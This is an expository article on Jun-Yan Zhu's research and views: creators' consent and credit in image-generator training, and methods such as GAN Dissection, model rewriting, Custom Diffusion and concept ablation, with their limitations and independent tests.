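# Jun-Yan Zhu on removing concepts from image generators and crediting the people whose images trained them

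## Jun-Yan Zhu and what he thinks creators are owed

Jun-Yan Zhu is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on generative image models, which learn from a large collection of pictures to make new ones. He co-wrote several of the field's best-known papers. Since 2023 he has also argued, in talks and in print with co-authors, that artists and photographers whose pictures train these models should be able to remove their work, or get credit and payment if they leave it in. With students and colleagues at Adobe, he has built methods for doing both in existing models.

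Zhu earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2012. He began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, according to Facebook Research, which made him a fellow in 2015. He finished it at Berkeley in 2017 under Alexei Efros, according to ACM SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics association that later gave his dissertation an award. He then did postdoctoral work at MIT and was a research scientist at Adobe Research before returning to Carnegie Mellon, where he leads the Generative Intelligence Lab. The university's faculty directory now lists him as an associate professor, though its *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* (2026) gives his title as assistant professor.

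Zhu became known for his work on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes, until the generator's pictures are hard to distinguish from photographs.

In 2017 Zhu was second author, after Phillip Isola, of the paper that introduced pix2pix, which uses a GAN to turn one kind of picture into another, such as an outline into a photograph, after training on matched pairs. Many people discovered it through edges2cats, a web demo by Christopher Hesse that filled in their doodles with cat fur. CycleGAN, which Zhu and Taesung Park led the same year, doesn't need matched pairs. It can learn from unrelated sets of horse and zebra photographs because it requires a picture translated into the other kind and back again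 to closely match the original.

Some of this work ended up in commercial software. On his homepage, Zhu lists Photoshop filters partly built on CycleGAN and says Custom Diffusion, a 2023 method for teaching a model new concepts, contributed to Firefly, Adobe's image generator. So Zhu objects to how generators use people's pictures, but he also builds generators himself, often with Adobe employees. He is well placed to know what is technically feasible and has little reason to want the technology gone.

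### Consent, opting out and credit

Zhu makes the complaint most bluntly in a guest lecture to an MIT class, *Ensuring Data Ownership in Generative Visual Models*. He first runs through a decade of image generators, many of them his own, and the money that start-ups have raised on them. He then shows a slide headed "Data Comes from People!" and moves on to lawsuits, the Hollywood strikes and artists' protest posts. He tells the class that generative models use the work of artists, photographers and other creators "without Consent" and "without Compensation".

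Zhu's examples do not all have the same legal basis. Under copyright he lists copyrighted images, company logos and the styles of living artists, and he shows what Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, produces when someone asks for a boat in the style of the painter Greg Rutkowski. On another slide he sets Grumpy Cat, a pet whose permanent scowl made her famous online, beside the European Union's right to erasure. Copyright generally protects a particular painting but not a style, and the right to erasure covers personal data about people, so it does not apply to a cat. Zhu's position makes better sense as a claim about what creators are owed than as a description of current law.

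In *Enabling Collaboration between Human Creators and Generative Visual Models*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Zhu (2023) asked whether to ban generative models and answered that they and human creators "can coexist", provided that creators take part in both building and using the models and get credit for it. He defended the same thesis in March 2025 at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, in *Enabling Collaboration between Creators and Generative Models*. There he asked how creators can opt out easily and how to credit them for what they contribute, and no longer raised the question of a ban.

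Coexistence, as Zhu describes it, depends partly on control over what the model produces. A generator that follows an illustrator's own sketch is closer to a tool for illustrators, while one that takes only a sentence is a substitute for hiring them. Much of his research, from pix2pix onward, has gone into the first kind. But this argument is about what software could allow, and it doesn't settle the question about jobs that Zhu raises in these talks, because a tool that illustrators like may also let one of them do the work of five.

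Control over outputs does nothing for people who never wanted to be in the training set. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), Zhu and his co-authors write that anyone who makes images should be free to "opt out from large-scale models at any time", and that this right should cover all of a creator's pictures. Zhu is the last of six authors, so the view is not his alone, but the website of his lab, Carnegie Mellon University's Generative Intelligence Lab, also asks how to let creators opt in or out "at any time".

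Zhu also thinks creators who let their work be used for training should be compensated. Zhu (2024), in *Ensuring Data Ownership in Generative Visual Models*, a talk at the University of Pennsylvania with the same title as the MIT lecture, asked how to compensate creators properly if they opt in. In the MIT lecture he summarizes his aims as "Enable Opt-out" and "Incentivize Opt-in", and points out that platforms for creative work already do both routinely. A stock-photo agency, for example, can take down a picture when the photographer asks, and can pay the photographer each time a customer licenses it. Zhu wants something comparable for image generators, so his group works on data attribution, or estimating which training images most influenced a given output.

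In these talks, Zhu refers to both "opting in" and a right to opt out, and does not choose between them. If the wrong is that companies took pictures without consent, the natural remedy would seem to be asking first, as "opting in" suggests. A right to opt out falls short of that, because pictures are used for training unless their makers notice and object, which puts the work on the people who were wronged. Zhu's methods would be of some use under either rule, since people who gave permission can also change their minds.

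He also doesn't think engineering will be enough. "We also need more work in both legislation and how to regulate AI," he said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Addressing Copyright, Compensation Issues in Generative AI* (2023), where he also held researchers in the field responsible for dealing with the social problems it creates. He did not say what the legislation should contain, and his stated views on policy go little further. They concern who owns training data and, more briefly, misuse of the models. One of his examples in the MIT lecture is a version of Stable Diffusion that no longer combines children with guns. His stated views include no opinion on whether advanced AI endangers humanity, and it would be a mistake to infer one from his work on removing concepts from models.

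### How a diffusion model learns a picture

To see why leaving a model is harder than leaving a photo agency, it helps to know what happens to a picture during training. Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Suppose the training set contains a photograph with the caption "photo of a Grumpy Cat". Training begins by spoiling the photograph with noise, like the static on an old television. Kumari and colleagues write the result as

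$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $t$ counts how far the spoiling has gone. The number $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. When it is 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. By the last step practically nothing but static remains.

The neural network, $\Phi$, receives the spoiled picture, the caption $c$ and the step $t$, and has to guess what noise went in. Its score is the noise-prediction loss:

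$$\mathcal{L}(x,c) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,x,c,t}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \Phi(x_t,c,t)\rVert\,\big]$$

The double bars measure the distance between the true noise and the guess. The factor $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, captions, noise levels and random draws of noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this average.

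Guessing noise can teach a network to draw because a guess about the noise is also a guess about the picture, which is what remains when the noise is subtracted. The network can rely on what is still visible when the noise is light, but when hardly any of the cat can be seen, it does better if it has learned what pictures with "Grumpy Cat" in their captions tend to look like.

Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure static instead of a photograph. The user types "photo of a Grumpy Cat", and the program gives the network the static and those words. The network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and these steps repeat until a picture emerges (Kumari and colleagues used 50 rounds in their evaluations). Different static gives a different picture. The program never looks anything up in the training set during this process, so whatever the model has kept of Grumpy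 Cat is in its weights.

Developers can keep adjusting those weights after the main training ends. This further training, called fine-tuning, uses a small set of data and often the same loss. It needs far less computation than training from scratch because it starts from weights that already work. Fine-tuning on more photographs of Grumpy Cat with the same caption would make the model's images of her more accurate, while using pictures of something else with that caption would change what the model generates from those words.

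The words themselves act on the picture in the cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns each word of "photo of a Grumpy Cat" into a list of numbers. Two matrices of weights convert that list into a "key" and a "value", while a third converts each patch of the half-finished picture into a "query". The layer compares the patch's query with the key of every word, and the better the match, the more of that word's value it mixes into the patch. In the usual notation the output is

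$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the queries, keys and values. The softmax function turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and dividing by the square root of $d$, the length of a key, keeps the matches from growing too large. A patch where a face is forming might draw mostly on "Grumpy" and "Cat", and a patch of carpet much less.

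In Stable Diffusion, the caption affects the image through the key and value matrices, which are a small fraction of the network. They are therefore an obvious place to intervene when trying to change what one phrase produces and leave the rest alone.

### Why opting out is hard once training is over

Before training, a developer can honour an opt-out by deleting the image from a list of files. Deleting the file doesn't work after training, because the image has already changed the model's weights. The photograph of Grumpy Cat changed a great many weights by a tiny amount, and the next picture changed many of the same weights again. Developers don't normally record which change came from which photograph. Even if they did, subtracting the cat's changes would not restore the model that training would have produced without her, because every later change depended on the earlier ones. This is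 what Zhu means when he says in the MIT lecture that training data are "entangled in the model weights". He also describes a difficulty for payment in the lecture. Customers see only the generated pictures and never the training images behind them, so there is nothing like a licence fee or a download count to share out.

The clean solution is to remove the picture from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. Zhu lists this as the first option in his lecture but dismisses it as too slow and too expensive. He also links to a search of the training data for "grumpy cat", which suggests another difficulty. Different people have uploaded many copies of a famous cat picture or painting to the web, and removing it means finding them all.

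Kumari and colleagues object to the cost of retraining a model for every opt-out request, and that objection is hard to dispute. A developer could instead collect requests and leave those pictures out of the next model, which it was probably going to train anyway. That would be much cheaper, but an artist who opted out in February would still be imitated until the new model arrived, and perhaps afterwards if the old one stayed in use. The expense therefore comes largely from letting artists opt out "at any time", and someone who accepts a slower exit has less need of Zhu's methods.

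Researchers in machine unlearning had already looked for ways to adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Kumari and colleagues object that these methods typically require quantities such as the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each pair of its weights. The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, that is a billion billion entries, far too many to compute or store, so researchers have to approximate it.

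The cost of computation is also an obstacle to paying creators. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, on which Zhu is the last author, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) note that platforms typically charge 5 to 10 cents for an image, while tracing that image to its sources with earlier methods could cost orders of magnitude more.

The remaining way to let artists opt out is to edit the finished model directly, changing the weights that matter for Grumpy Cat and disturbing the others as little as possible. That requires some idea of where in the network a concept is represented. Zhu and his collaborators had begun to study this in GANs several years before artists started asking to opt out.

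## Finding, rewriting and adding concepts inside an image generator

Between 2018 and 2022, Zhu helped develop three methods for examining or changing the inside of a trained image generator. GAN Dissection finds the parts of a GAN that draw a given object. Model rewriting changes one of the rules a GAN follows, and Custom Diffusion teaches a text-to-image model a concept that was missing from its training data. The later work on removing concepts builds on these three papers, though none of them is about opting out.

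### Finding the units that draw an object

A GAN's generator builds a picture in a series of layers. Each layer contains hundreds of units, and each unit produces an activation map, a small grid of numbers that are high in some parts of the picture and low in others. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units whose maps line up with recognizable objects.

They worked with GANs that each draw one kind of scene, such as churches or dining rooms. For each unit, they enlarged the activation map to the size of the finished picture and kept only the area above a threshold. A separate segmentation program then labelled every pixel of the picture as table, wall, window and so on. The score for a unit $u$ and an object $c$ is the overlap between the two areas:

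$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|M_u\cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}\,|M_u\cup S_c|}$$

Here $M_u$ is the area where the unit is active, $S_c$ is the area that the program labels as the object, and the averages are taken over many generated pictures. A perfect match scores 1. One unit in the dining-room generator scored only 0.34 for tables, but it matched tables with different colours, materials and viewpoints. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of tables.

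Many units have no such meaning. When people described what each of 512 units in a living-room generator responded to, at least half of the descriptions shared a word for only 201 units.

Overlap is also just a correlation, since a unit could be active wherever there is a tree without helping to draw it. Bau and colleagues therefore forced units off, by setting their activations to zero, and on, by setting them to a fixed high value. They defined the causal effect of a set of units $U$ as the difference in how much of the object appears:

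$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that belong to the object. Most objects depended on several units at once, so the researchers used an optimizer to search for small sets with a large effect. When they switched off the tree units in the church generator, the trees went and the buildings stayed.

Some units produced blotches and other artifacts. A person could pick out 20 bad units from 512 in about ten minutes by looking at the ten pictures that activated each unit most. Switching off those 20 lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, and human raters found the repaired picture more realistic 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units changed nothing. The test used pictures in which the bad units were especially active,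 so the gain on an average picture was presumably smaller.

Some objects were harder to remove. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows but only shrank the tables and chairs. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. The researchers suspect that a GAN has little choice about objects that nearly always appear in a scene. If they are right, Grumpy Cat should be fairly easy to remove from a general image generator, because hardly any pictures depend on her. The style of an illustrator who has shaped everything the model draws for "fantasy art" might be harder to remove.

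### Rewriting one rule

A unit may contribute to several things, so switching it off can change more than intended. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues, with Zhu as fourth author, changed the weights instead. In one of their edits, a user copies a riding helmet from one generated picture, pastes it onto a horse's head in another, and points to a few more horse heads. The GAN then draws hats on horses of all shapes and poses, although its training data contained no horse with a hat. An edit takes about eight seconds to apply.

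The method treats a layer of the network as a memory. The layer receives a list of numbers $k$, the key, which describes what is at one spot in the picture (the top of a horse's head, say). It multiplies the key by its weight matrix $W$ and returns another list $v$, the value, which determines the shapes that appear there. These are not the keys and values of cross-attention, though the idea of looking something up is similar. The user wants to change one entry, so that the horse-head key $k_*$ returns the hat value $v_*$. Many weight matrices would do that and ruin everything else. The authors look for the one that disturbs the existing entries least:

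$$W_1=\arg\min_W \lVert V-WK\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1k_*=v_*$$

where $K$ and $V$ collect the old keys and values. The solution has a simple form:

$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad C=KK^{\top}$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix, $\Lambda$ is a column of numbers that depends on the hat, and $C$ records which features are common among the layer's keys. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times a single number, $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$. That number is large when $k$ shares the features that distinguish horse heads, and small when it shares only features common to most keys, so other horses get hats and the grass stays the same. The change to the matrix is called rank-one because every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Real layers include further, nonlinear steps, so the researchers find $\Lambda$ by gradual optimization, but still confine the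 change to the direction the formula gives.

That restriction makes the edit precise. In a test on 10,000 generated churches, a slightly looser version with ten directions turned 92% of dome pixels into spires. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same request converted 41% and changed the rest of the picture far more (0.36 against 0.02 on a scale of perceptual difference). Other edits worked less well. Only 49% of dome pixels became trees, and an edit meant to make faces smile raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%. An edit to remove glasses left the side pieces of some frames behind.

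The edit most relevant to opting out removed watermarks. The church GAN had learned to reproduce the text overlaid on stock photographs, and 1,000 of its pictures contained 90 visible watermarks. Switching off 30 units, as in *GAN Dissection*, left six watermarks. Switching off 60 left four and began to alter the churches. A single rank-one edit removed all the watermarks. But this would do little to satisfy a stock agency, because whatever else the GAN had learned from the agency's photographs was still in the weights.

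The technique has outlasted GANs. Bau and other researchers later used rank-one updates to edit single facts in language models, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapted the method to image-recognition programs, so users could correct one that failed to recognize cars with wooden wheels. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still builds on the method.

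### Adding a pet, an object or a style

Text-to-image models can draw almost any dog, but they can't draw your own dog because it was not in the training set and no description is exact enough. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues introduced Custom Diffusion in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) to solve this problem with as few as four photographs.

Each photograph gets a caption such as "photo of a V\* dog". V\* is a new token, an invented word that starts with the numerical representation of a very rare word. Training adjusts that representation until it stands for this particular dog. The category name stays in the caption so that the model can use what it has already learned about dogs. After training, the owner can ask for a V\* dog wearing sunglasses or in a swimming pool.

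To decide which weights to train, Zhu and his coauthors first fine-tuned the entire network and measured how much each layer's weights changed. The cross-attention layers changed most, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. Inside those layers, only the key and value matrices receive the text. Custom Diffusion therefore trains those matrices and V\*, about 3% of the model, and freezes everything else.

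With only four photographs to train on, the model can easily learn too much from them. After training on pictures of a moongate, a circular garden gate, it drew something like a moongate when prompted for a moon. The remedy is to also train on 200 regularization images, which are real pictures from a public dataset with captions similar to the new caption. These help the model keep what it had learned about ordinary moons and gates. Without them, a measure of the distance between the model's pictures and real pictures of similar things (lower is better) rose from 21 to 33. Using pictures the model had generated instead of real ones was no better, at 35.

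Training took about 6 minutes on two A100 graphics processors, and the changed weights took up 75 MB. DreamBooth, a rival method that fine-tunes the whole diffusion network, took about an hour on four A100s and needed 3 GB of storage. Wang, Efros and colleagues report the same 6 minutes and 75 MB in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. This efficiency allowed them to train more than 18,000 customized models to test attribution methods.

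Custom Diffusion had a small advantage over DreamBooth in quality. Human judges preferred Custom Diffusion's pictures 57% of the time for resemblance to the original object and 54% of the time for fidelity to the prompt. On a larger set of 101 concepts, DreamBooth did slightly better on resemblance.

The gap was wider when a prompt called for two new concepts at once, such as a particular cat beside a particular chair. One way to get both is to train on both sets of photographs together. The other is to train separately and merge the results, which takes about two seconds:

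$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\lVert WC_{\text{reg}}^{\top}-W_0C_{\text{reg}}^{\top}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad WC^{\top}=V$$

$C$ holds the text features of the captions for the new concepts, and $V$ holds the outputs that the separately trained matrices give for those features. $C_{\text{reg}}$ holds the features of about 1,000 random captions. The problem is nearly the same as with the hat on the horse, since both require setting the outputs for a few chosen inputs while changing the others as little as possible. Training the concepts together gave somewhat better pictures than merging, but merging lets people combine concepts they trained separately.

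The model struggled to put a pet cat and a pet dog in one picture, apparently because the words "cat" and "dog" acted on the same patches, a problem the original Stable Diffusion had too. Combining three or more new concepts was also difficult. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023), which proposes a competing method, says Custom Diffusion merges concepts efficiently but criticizes its fidelity, even for single concepts.

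Many customization methods since Custom Diffusion add extra encoders to the model, according to *Equilibrated Diffusion* (2026). *IC-Custom* (2025) describes a shift from the type of network that Custom Diffusion modified to diffusion transformers such as FLUX. People now usually share customized models using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and stores a compact change to them in a separate file called an adapter. Kumari and colleagues had tried something similar. They could compress their own weight changes fivefold into a low-rank form with little loss, but imposing that form during training gave worse results.

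### Imitating artists and real people

Custom Diffusion can learn an artist's style as readily as it can learn what a particular dog looks like. The researchers demonstrated this with 13 pictures by the artist Mia Tang and 15 by Aaron Hertzmann, and they thank both for sharing their artwork. The procedure works without such permission, so anyone can do the same with an illustrator's pictures saved from the web, or with photographs of a classmate or an actress.

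The paper discusses this only briefly. Kumari and colleagues expected their method to open large models to everyday users and to help them in "sharing millions of fine-tuned concepts". They acknowledged that "the dangers of generative technology accompany our method as well" and suggested reliably detecting fake images as a remedy. Detection would help against a forged news photograph, but it would do much less for an illustrator whose clients know they are buying an imitation, or for a woman in a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake.

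Large-scale sharing did follow, and much of it involved real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two popular repositories, Civitai and Hugging Face, and identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of about 2,000 models the researchers examined more closely, 96% targeted women, with no sign that any had consented. Many of the models had tags or descriptions that pointed to sexual use, which the platforms' rules forbade. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so their evidence covers what uploaders advertised, not what users made. It also excludes models traded privately.

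Most of these models are LoRA adapters, so it would be unfair to blame Custom Diffusion for them. Two other customization methods, DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, were also already public when it appeared. Zhu's group provided one of several demonstrations that customization could be done quickly, with little computing power, and shared easily, and these qualities make the misuse hard to contain.

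The evidence for artists is more anecdotal. The best-known case involves the American illustrator Hollie Mengert. According to *StyleProtect* (2025), someone fine-tuned a diffusion model on a small set of her artworks, and pictures that closely mimicked her style then circulated without attribution. *StyleGuard* (2025) calls such incidents widespread, citing articles from 2022. Both papers propose that artists slightly alter their pictures before publishing them, so that a model trained on them learns the style badly. *StyleProtect* targets cross-attention layers, the part of the network that Custom Diffusion trains. Such defences can't protect pictures that are already online.

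Platforms have to recognize offending models before they can remove them. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that moderators still rely heavily on the descriptions, tags and sample images that uploaders provide, which an uploader with something to hide can leave out. They instead examine the adapter itself. Their program first measures how strongly each of many prompts lines up with the main directions of the adapter's weight change, without generating any images. It then generates images for the few best candidates, with and without the adapter, to show what the adapter adds. The task resembles the one in *GAN Dissection*, except that the moderator doesn't have a list of objects to check against.

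Some abuse no longer requires customization. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

Fine-tuning can restore a concept that a developer has removed from a model. If a developer removes an artist's style to protect her but then lets users download the weights, they might bring the style back by fine-tuning the model on a few of her pictures.

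## Removing a concept from a model and checking that it is gone

Custom Diffusion adds a concept by fine-tuning a small part of a model. In 2023 Kumari and colleagues built on its code to remove concepts instead, a procedure they call concept ablation. An image generator has to draw something for every prompt, so before removing Grumpy Cat they had to decide what the model should draw when a user asks for her. They chose an ordinary cat. They call Grumpy Cat the target concept and "cat" the anchor concept, which should be broader than the target or similar to it.

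### Turning Grumpy Cat into any cat

The researchers asked ChatGPT for 200 captions containing the word "cat" and had Stable Diffusion draw 1,000 pictures from them. Each training example consists of one of these pictures, the caption that produced it, and the same caption with "cat" replaced by "Grumpy Cat". The examples include no photographs of Grumpy Cat, so her owners would not have to supply any and the developer would not have to search the training set for copies.

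The aim is to make the model respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it used to respond to "cat":

$$\arg\min_{\hat\Phi}\; D_{KL}\big(p(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c)\,\big\Vert\,p_{\hat\Phi}(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c^*)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the caption with "cat", $c^*$ is the caption with "Grumpy Cat", $\hat\Phi$ is the network during fine-tuning, and $x_{0\ldots T}$ is the whole sequence from static to finished picture. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

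Nobody can compute this over all possible pictures, but it simplifies. The divergence splits into a sum with one term for each step of generation. At each step the model draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution. The width of that distribution is fixed, and its centre depends on the current picture and the predicted noise. Two normal distributions of equal width differ only in their centres, and the current picture is the same for both captions. All that remains is the gap between two noise predictions:

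$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \Phi(x_t,c,t)-\hat\Phi(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert\,\big]$$

$\Phi$ is the original network. Minimizing this exactly would mean keeping two large networks in memory and running the original one afresh to produce half-finished pictures. The researchers took two shortcuts. They made the noisy pictures by adding noise to the 1,000 cats they already had, and they used the network they were training for both predictions:

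$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big(\hat\Phi(x_t,c,t)\big)-\hat\Phi(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert\,\big]$$

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient. The program computes the prediction for "cat" but treats it as fixed when working out how to change the weights. Otherwise training could also reduce the difference between the two predictions by changing the one for "cat", for example by making ordinary cats look more like Grumpy Cat.

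Ordinary cats are still at some risk, because the two captions share a word, and changing what the model does with "Grumpy Cat" can change what it does with "cat". The researchers therefore added the usual noise-prediction loss on the cat pictures with their original captions, as a regularization term. The final loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x,c)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}(x,c,c^*)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1 for Grumpy Cat. Fine-tuning takes around five minutes per concept.

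### The alternatives they tried

A simpler version pairs "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a random cat and trains on the mislabelled pair with the ordinary loss. Kumari and colleagues call this noise-based ablation, because the network has to match the actual noise. They call the first version model-based. The noise-based version also worked, but it needed 200 training steps, compared with 100 for the model-based version, and did worse on Nemo and R2-D2.

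The most obvious approach is to reverse the training by showing the model pictures of Grumpy Cat and rewarding it for guessing the noise badly. In the results Zhu shows in his MIT lecture, Grumpy Cat disappeared, but British shorthairs also stopped looking normal, and longer training broke the model. This method rewards errors on Grumpy Cat without specifying what the model should draw instead, and it changes weights the model also uses to draw other cats. In the paper, removing R2-D2 this way damaged BB-8, another *Star Wars* robot, more than concept ablation did.

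The researchers also had to choose which weights to train. Changing only the text embedding, the numbers that represent the words, removed characters about as well as changing the cross-attention layers. But a user could still get the original fish or style by typing "Nemoo" or "Van Gough". Training the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers removed the concept even when the prompt misspelled it, but harmed surrounding concepts slightly more.

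In March 2023, the month Zhu's group released its paper, Rohit Gandikota, Joanna Materzyńska, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Bau published "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", which addressed the same problem with a method usually known as ESD. The two papers are easy to confuse, especially as Bau had worked with Zhu on GANs. ESD trains the model to move away from whatever the concept's name would add to a picture. It has no anchor, so the developer doesn't choose the replacement.

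### Characters, styles and copied pictures

Kumari and colleagues tested 16 removals, all on Stable Diffusion. Four targeted characters, turning Grumpy Cat into a cat, Snoopy into a dog, Nemo into a fish and R2-D2 into a robot. Four targeted the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí and Greg Rutkowski, with painting in general as the anchor. The other eight targeted memorized images, which are training pictures that the model reproduces almost exactly.

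For characters and styles, the researchers generated 200 pictures per concept from ten prompts and scored them with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a phrase. The targets largely disappeared, while related concepts such as Persian and Himalayan cats changed little. (The R2-D2 test was slightly too easy, since one of its ten prompts, "I'm not afraid of robots", doesn't mention R2-D2.) With longer training, a single model could lose all four characters or all four styles. Pictures of unrelated scenes worsened only slightly, with their Fréchet Inception Distance rising from 16.35 to an average of 16.99.

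Removing memorized images took more work. The researchers started from a caption known to trigger a copy and asked ChatGPT for paraphrases, but many of those triggered copies too. They added the three paraphrases that produced the most copies to the target prompts and used the ten that produced the fewest as anchors. They then generated 1,000 pictures from the anchors, discarded any that still resembled the original, and trained all the weights of the denoising network on the rest. This usually took 800 steps, or about 24 minutes at the speed the paper reports.

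| Memorized image | Near-copies before | Near-copies after |
|---|---|---|
| *The Long Dark* game trailer | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| *Captain Marvel* poster | 95.0% | 0.5% |
| *Bloodborne* game announcement | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| New Orleans house phone case | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Van Gogh café terrace | 56.5% | 1.5% |
| Tiger portrait by Lukas Holas | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Photograph of Ann Graham Lotz | 26.5% | 0.0% |
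| Canvas print with the letter M | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 60.1% | 0.3% |

These are the strongest results in the paper, though the test used the same captions that the training had targeted. They also concern only the copying of particular images. The anchor prompts for the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, for instance, include "Portrait of Anne Graham Lotz", so the edited model is supposed to keep drawing her without reproducing that photograph. This might satisfy a photographer, but it would not satisfy a person who wanted to be removed from the model altogether.

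The example of children with guns in Zhu's lecture comes from the paper's appendix. Kumari and colleagues used "kids" as the anchor and "kids with guns" as the target, and added separate regularization pictures of children and of guns so that the model could still draw each on its own. For prompts that asked for the combination, the pictures' similarity to "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while their similarity to "kids" fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. This is the paper's only test on unsafe content. The researchers did not test nudity, which is probably harder to remove because a model can produce it from prompts that never name it.

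### What the authors say their method leaves behind

After Van Gogh was removed, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*. The authors point out that a developer can remove that phrase as well, but someone has to discover the gap first, and a prolific artist has many titles. A variant trained on pictures of the target instead of the anchor did remove famous paintings, but it was slightly worse on characters. Removing a concept sometimes degraded surrounding concepts too. For example, Monet's style came out worse after Van Gogh's was removed.

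The authors also acknowledge that anyone with full access to the weights can restore the concept using tools such as Custom Diffusion. Removal is therefore more useful when a company keeps its model on its own servers than when it publishes the weights. In the appendix, they add that people could misuse the technique, for instance by making a model draw Garfield for anyone who asks for Grumpy Cat.

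Zhu states the doubts more bluntly in his lecture, where a slide on limitations includes the questions "Has it really been removed?" and "How many concepts can we remove?"

### Has it really been removed?

Since 2023, several groups have recovered supposedly removed concepts from models edited with a range of methods. Researchers had usually checked a removal by typing the concept's name and looking at the result. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that this check proves little, because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters. A picture without Grumpy Cat may mean that the model can no longer draw her, or only that it no longer connects her name with her appearance.

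They therefore distinguish two ways in which a removal can work. Destruction-based removal makes the concept itself unlikely. A prompt may still steer the model towards Grumpy Cat, but the model can't produce her and generates something similar instead. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with the steering, so the prompt leads the model to a different image, though the model may still be able to draw her.

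Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three painting styles. The team included Gandikota and Bau, whose own method, ESD, was closer to avoidance than destruction. The methods closest to destruction resisted recovery better but did more damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the backwards training that Zhu's group had rejected, a classifier recognized unrelated concepts in only 52% of pictures, compared with 70% to 75% after ESD or UCE, a fast method that edits the cross-attention weights directly. Lu and colleagues don't treat the division between avoidance and destruction as absolute, since some methods looked thorough in one test and shallow in another.

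Their study doesn't include concept ablation, but the method's design suggests that it works by avoidance. Its loss covers only how the model responds to the target's name, and the version for characters and styles changes only the layers where the text influences the image. UCE, which also redirects a target to an anchor in those layers, left clear traces. If this is right, concept ablation does little harm to other cats because its changes are so narrow, but they also leave knowledge of the target in the model.

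How much this matters depends on what the creator objects to. An illustrator who objects that customers can get imitations of her work by typing her name gets most of what she wants if that no longer works, but avoidance does very little for one who objects to the model having learned from her work at all.

### Independent tests of Zhu's method

Two later papers compared concept ablation with newer methods, both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that it removed concepts weakly. When the target was Snoopy, the match between the pictures and his name fell from 28.5 to 25.4, the smallest drop among five methods. When the target was Van Gogh, the match fell from 28.8 to 28.2, again the smallest drop, and the neighbouring styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio changed more than under any of the other four methods. Ordinary scenes, however, changed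 least.

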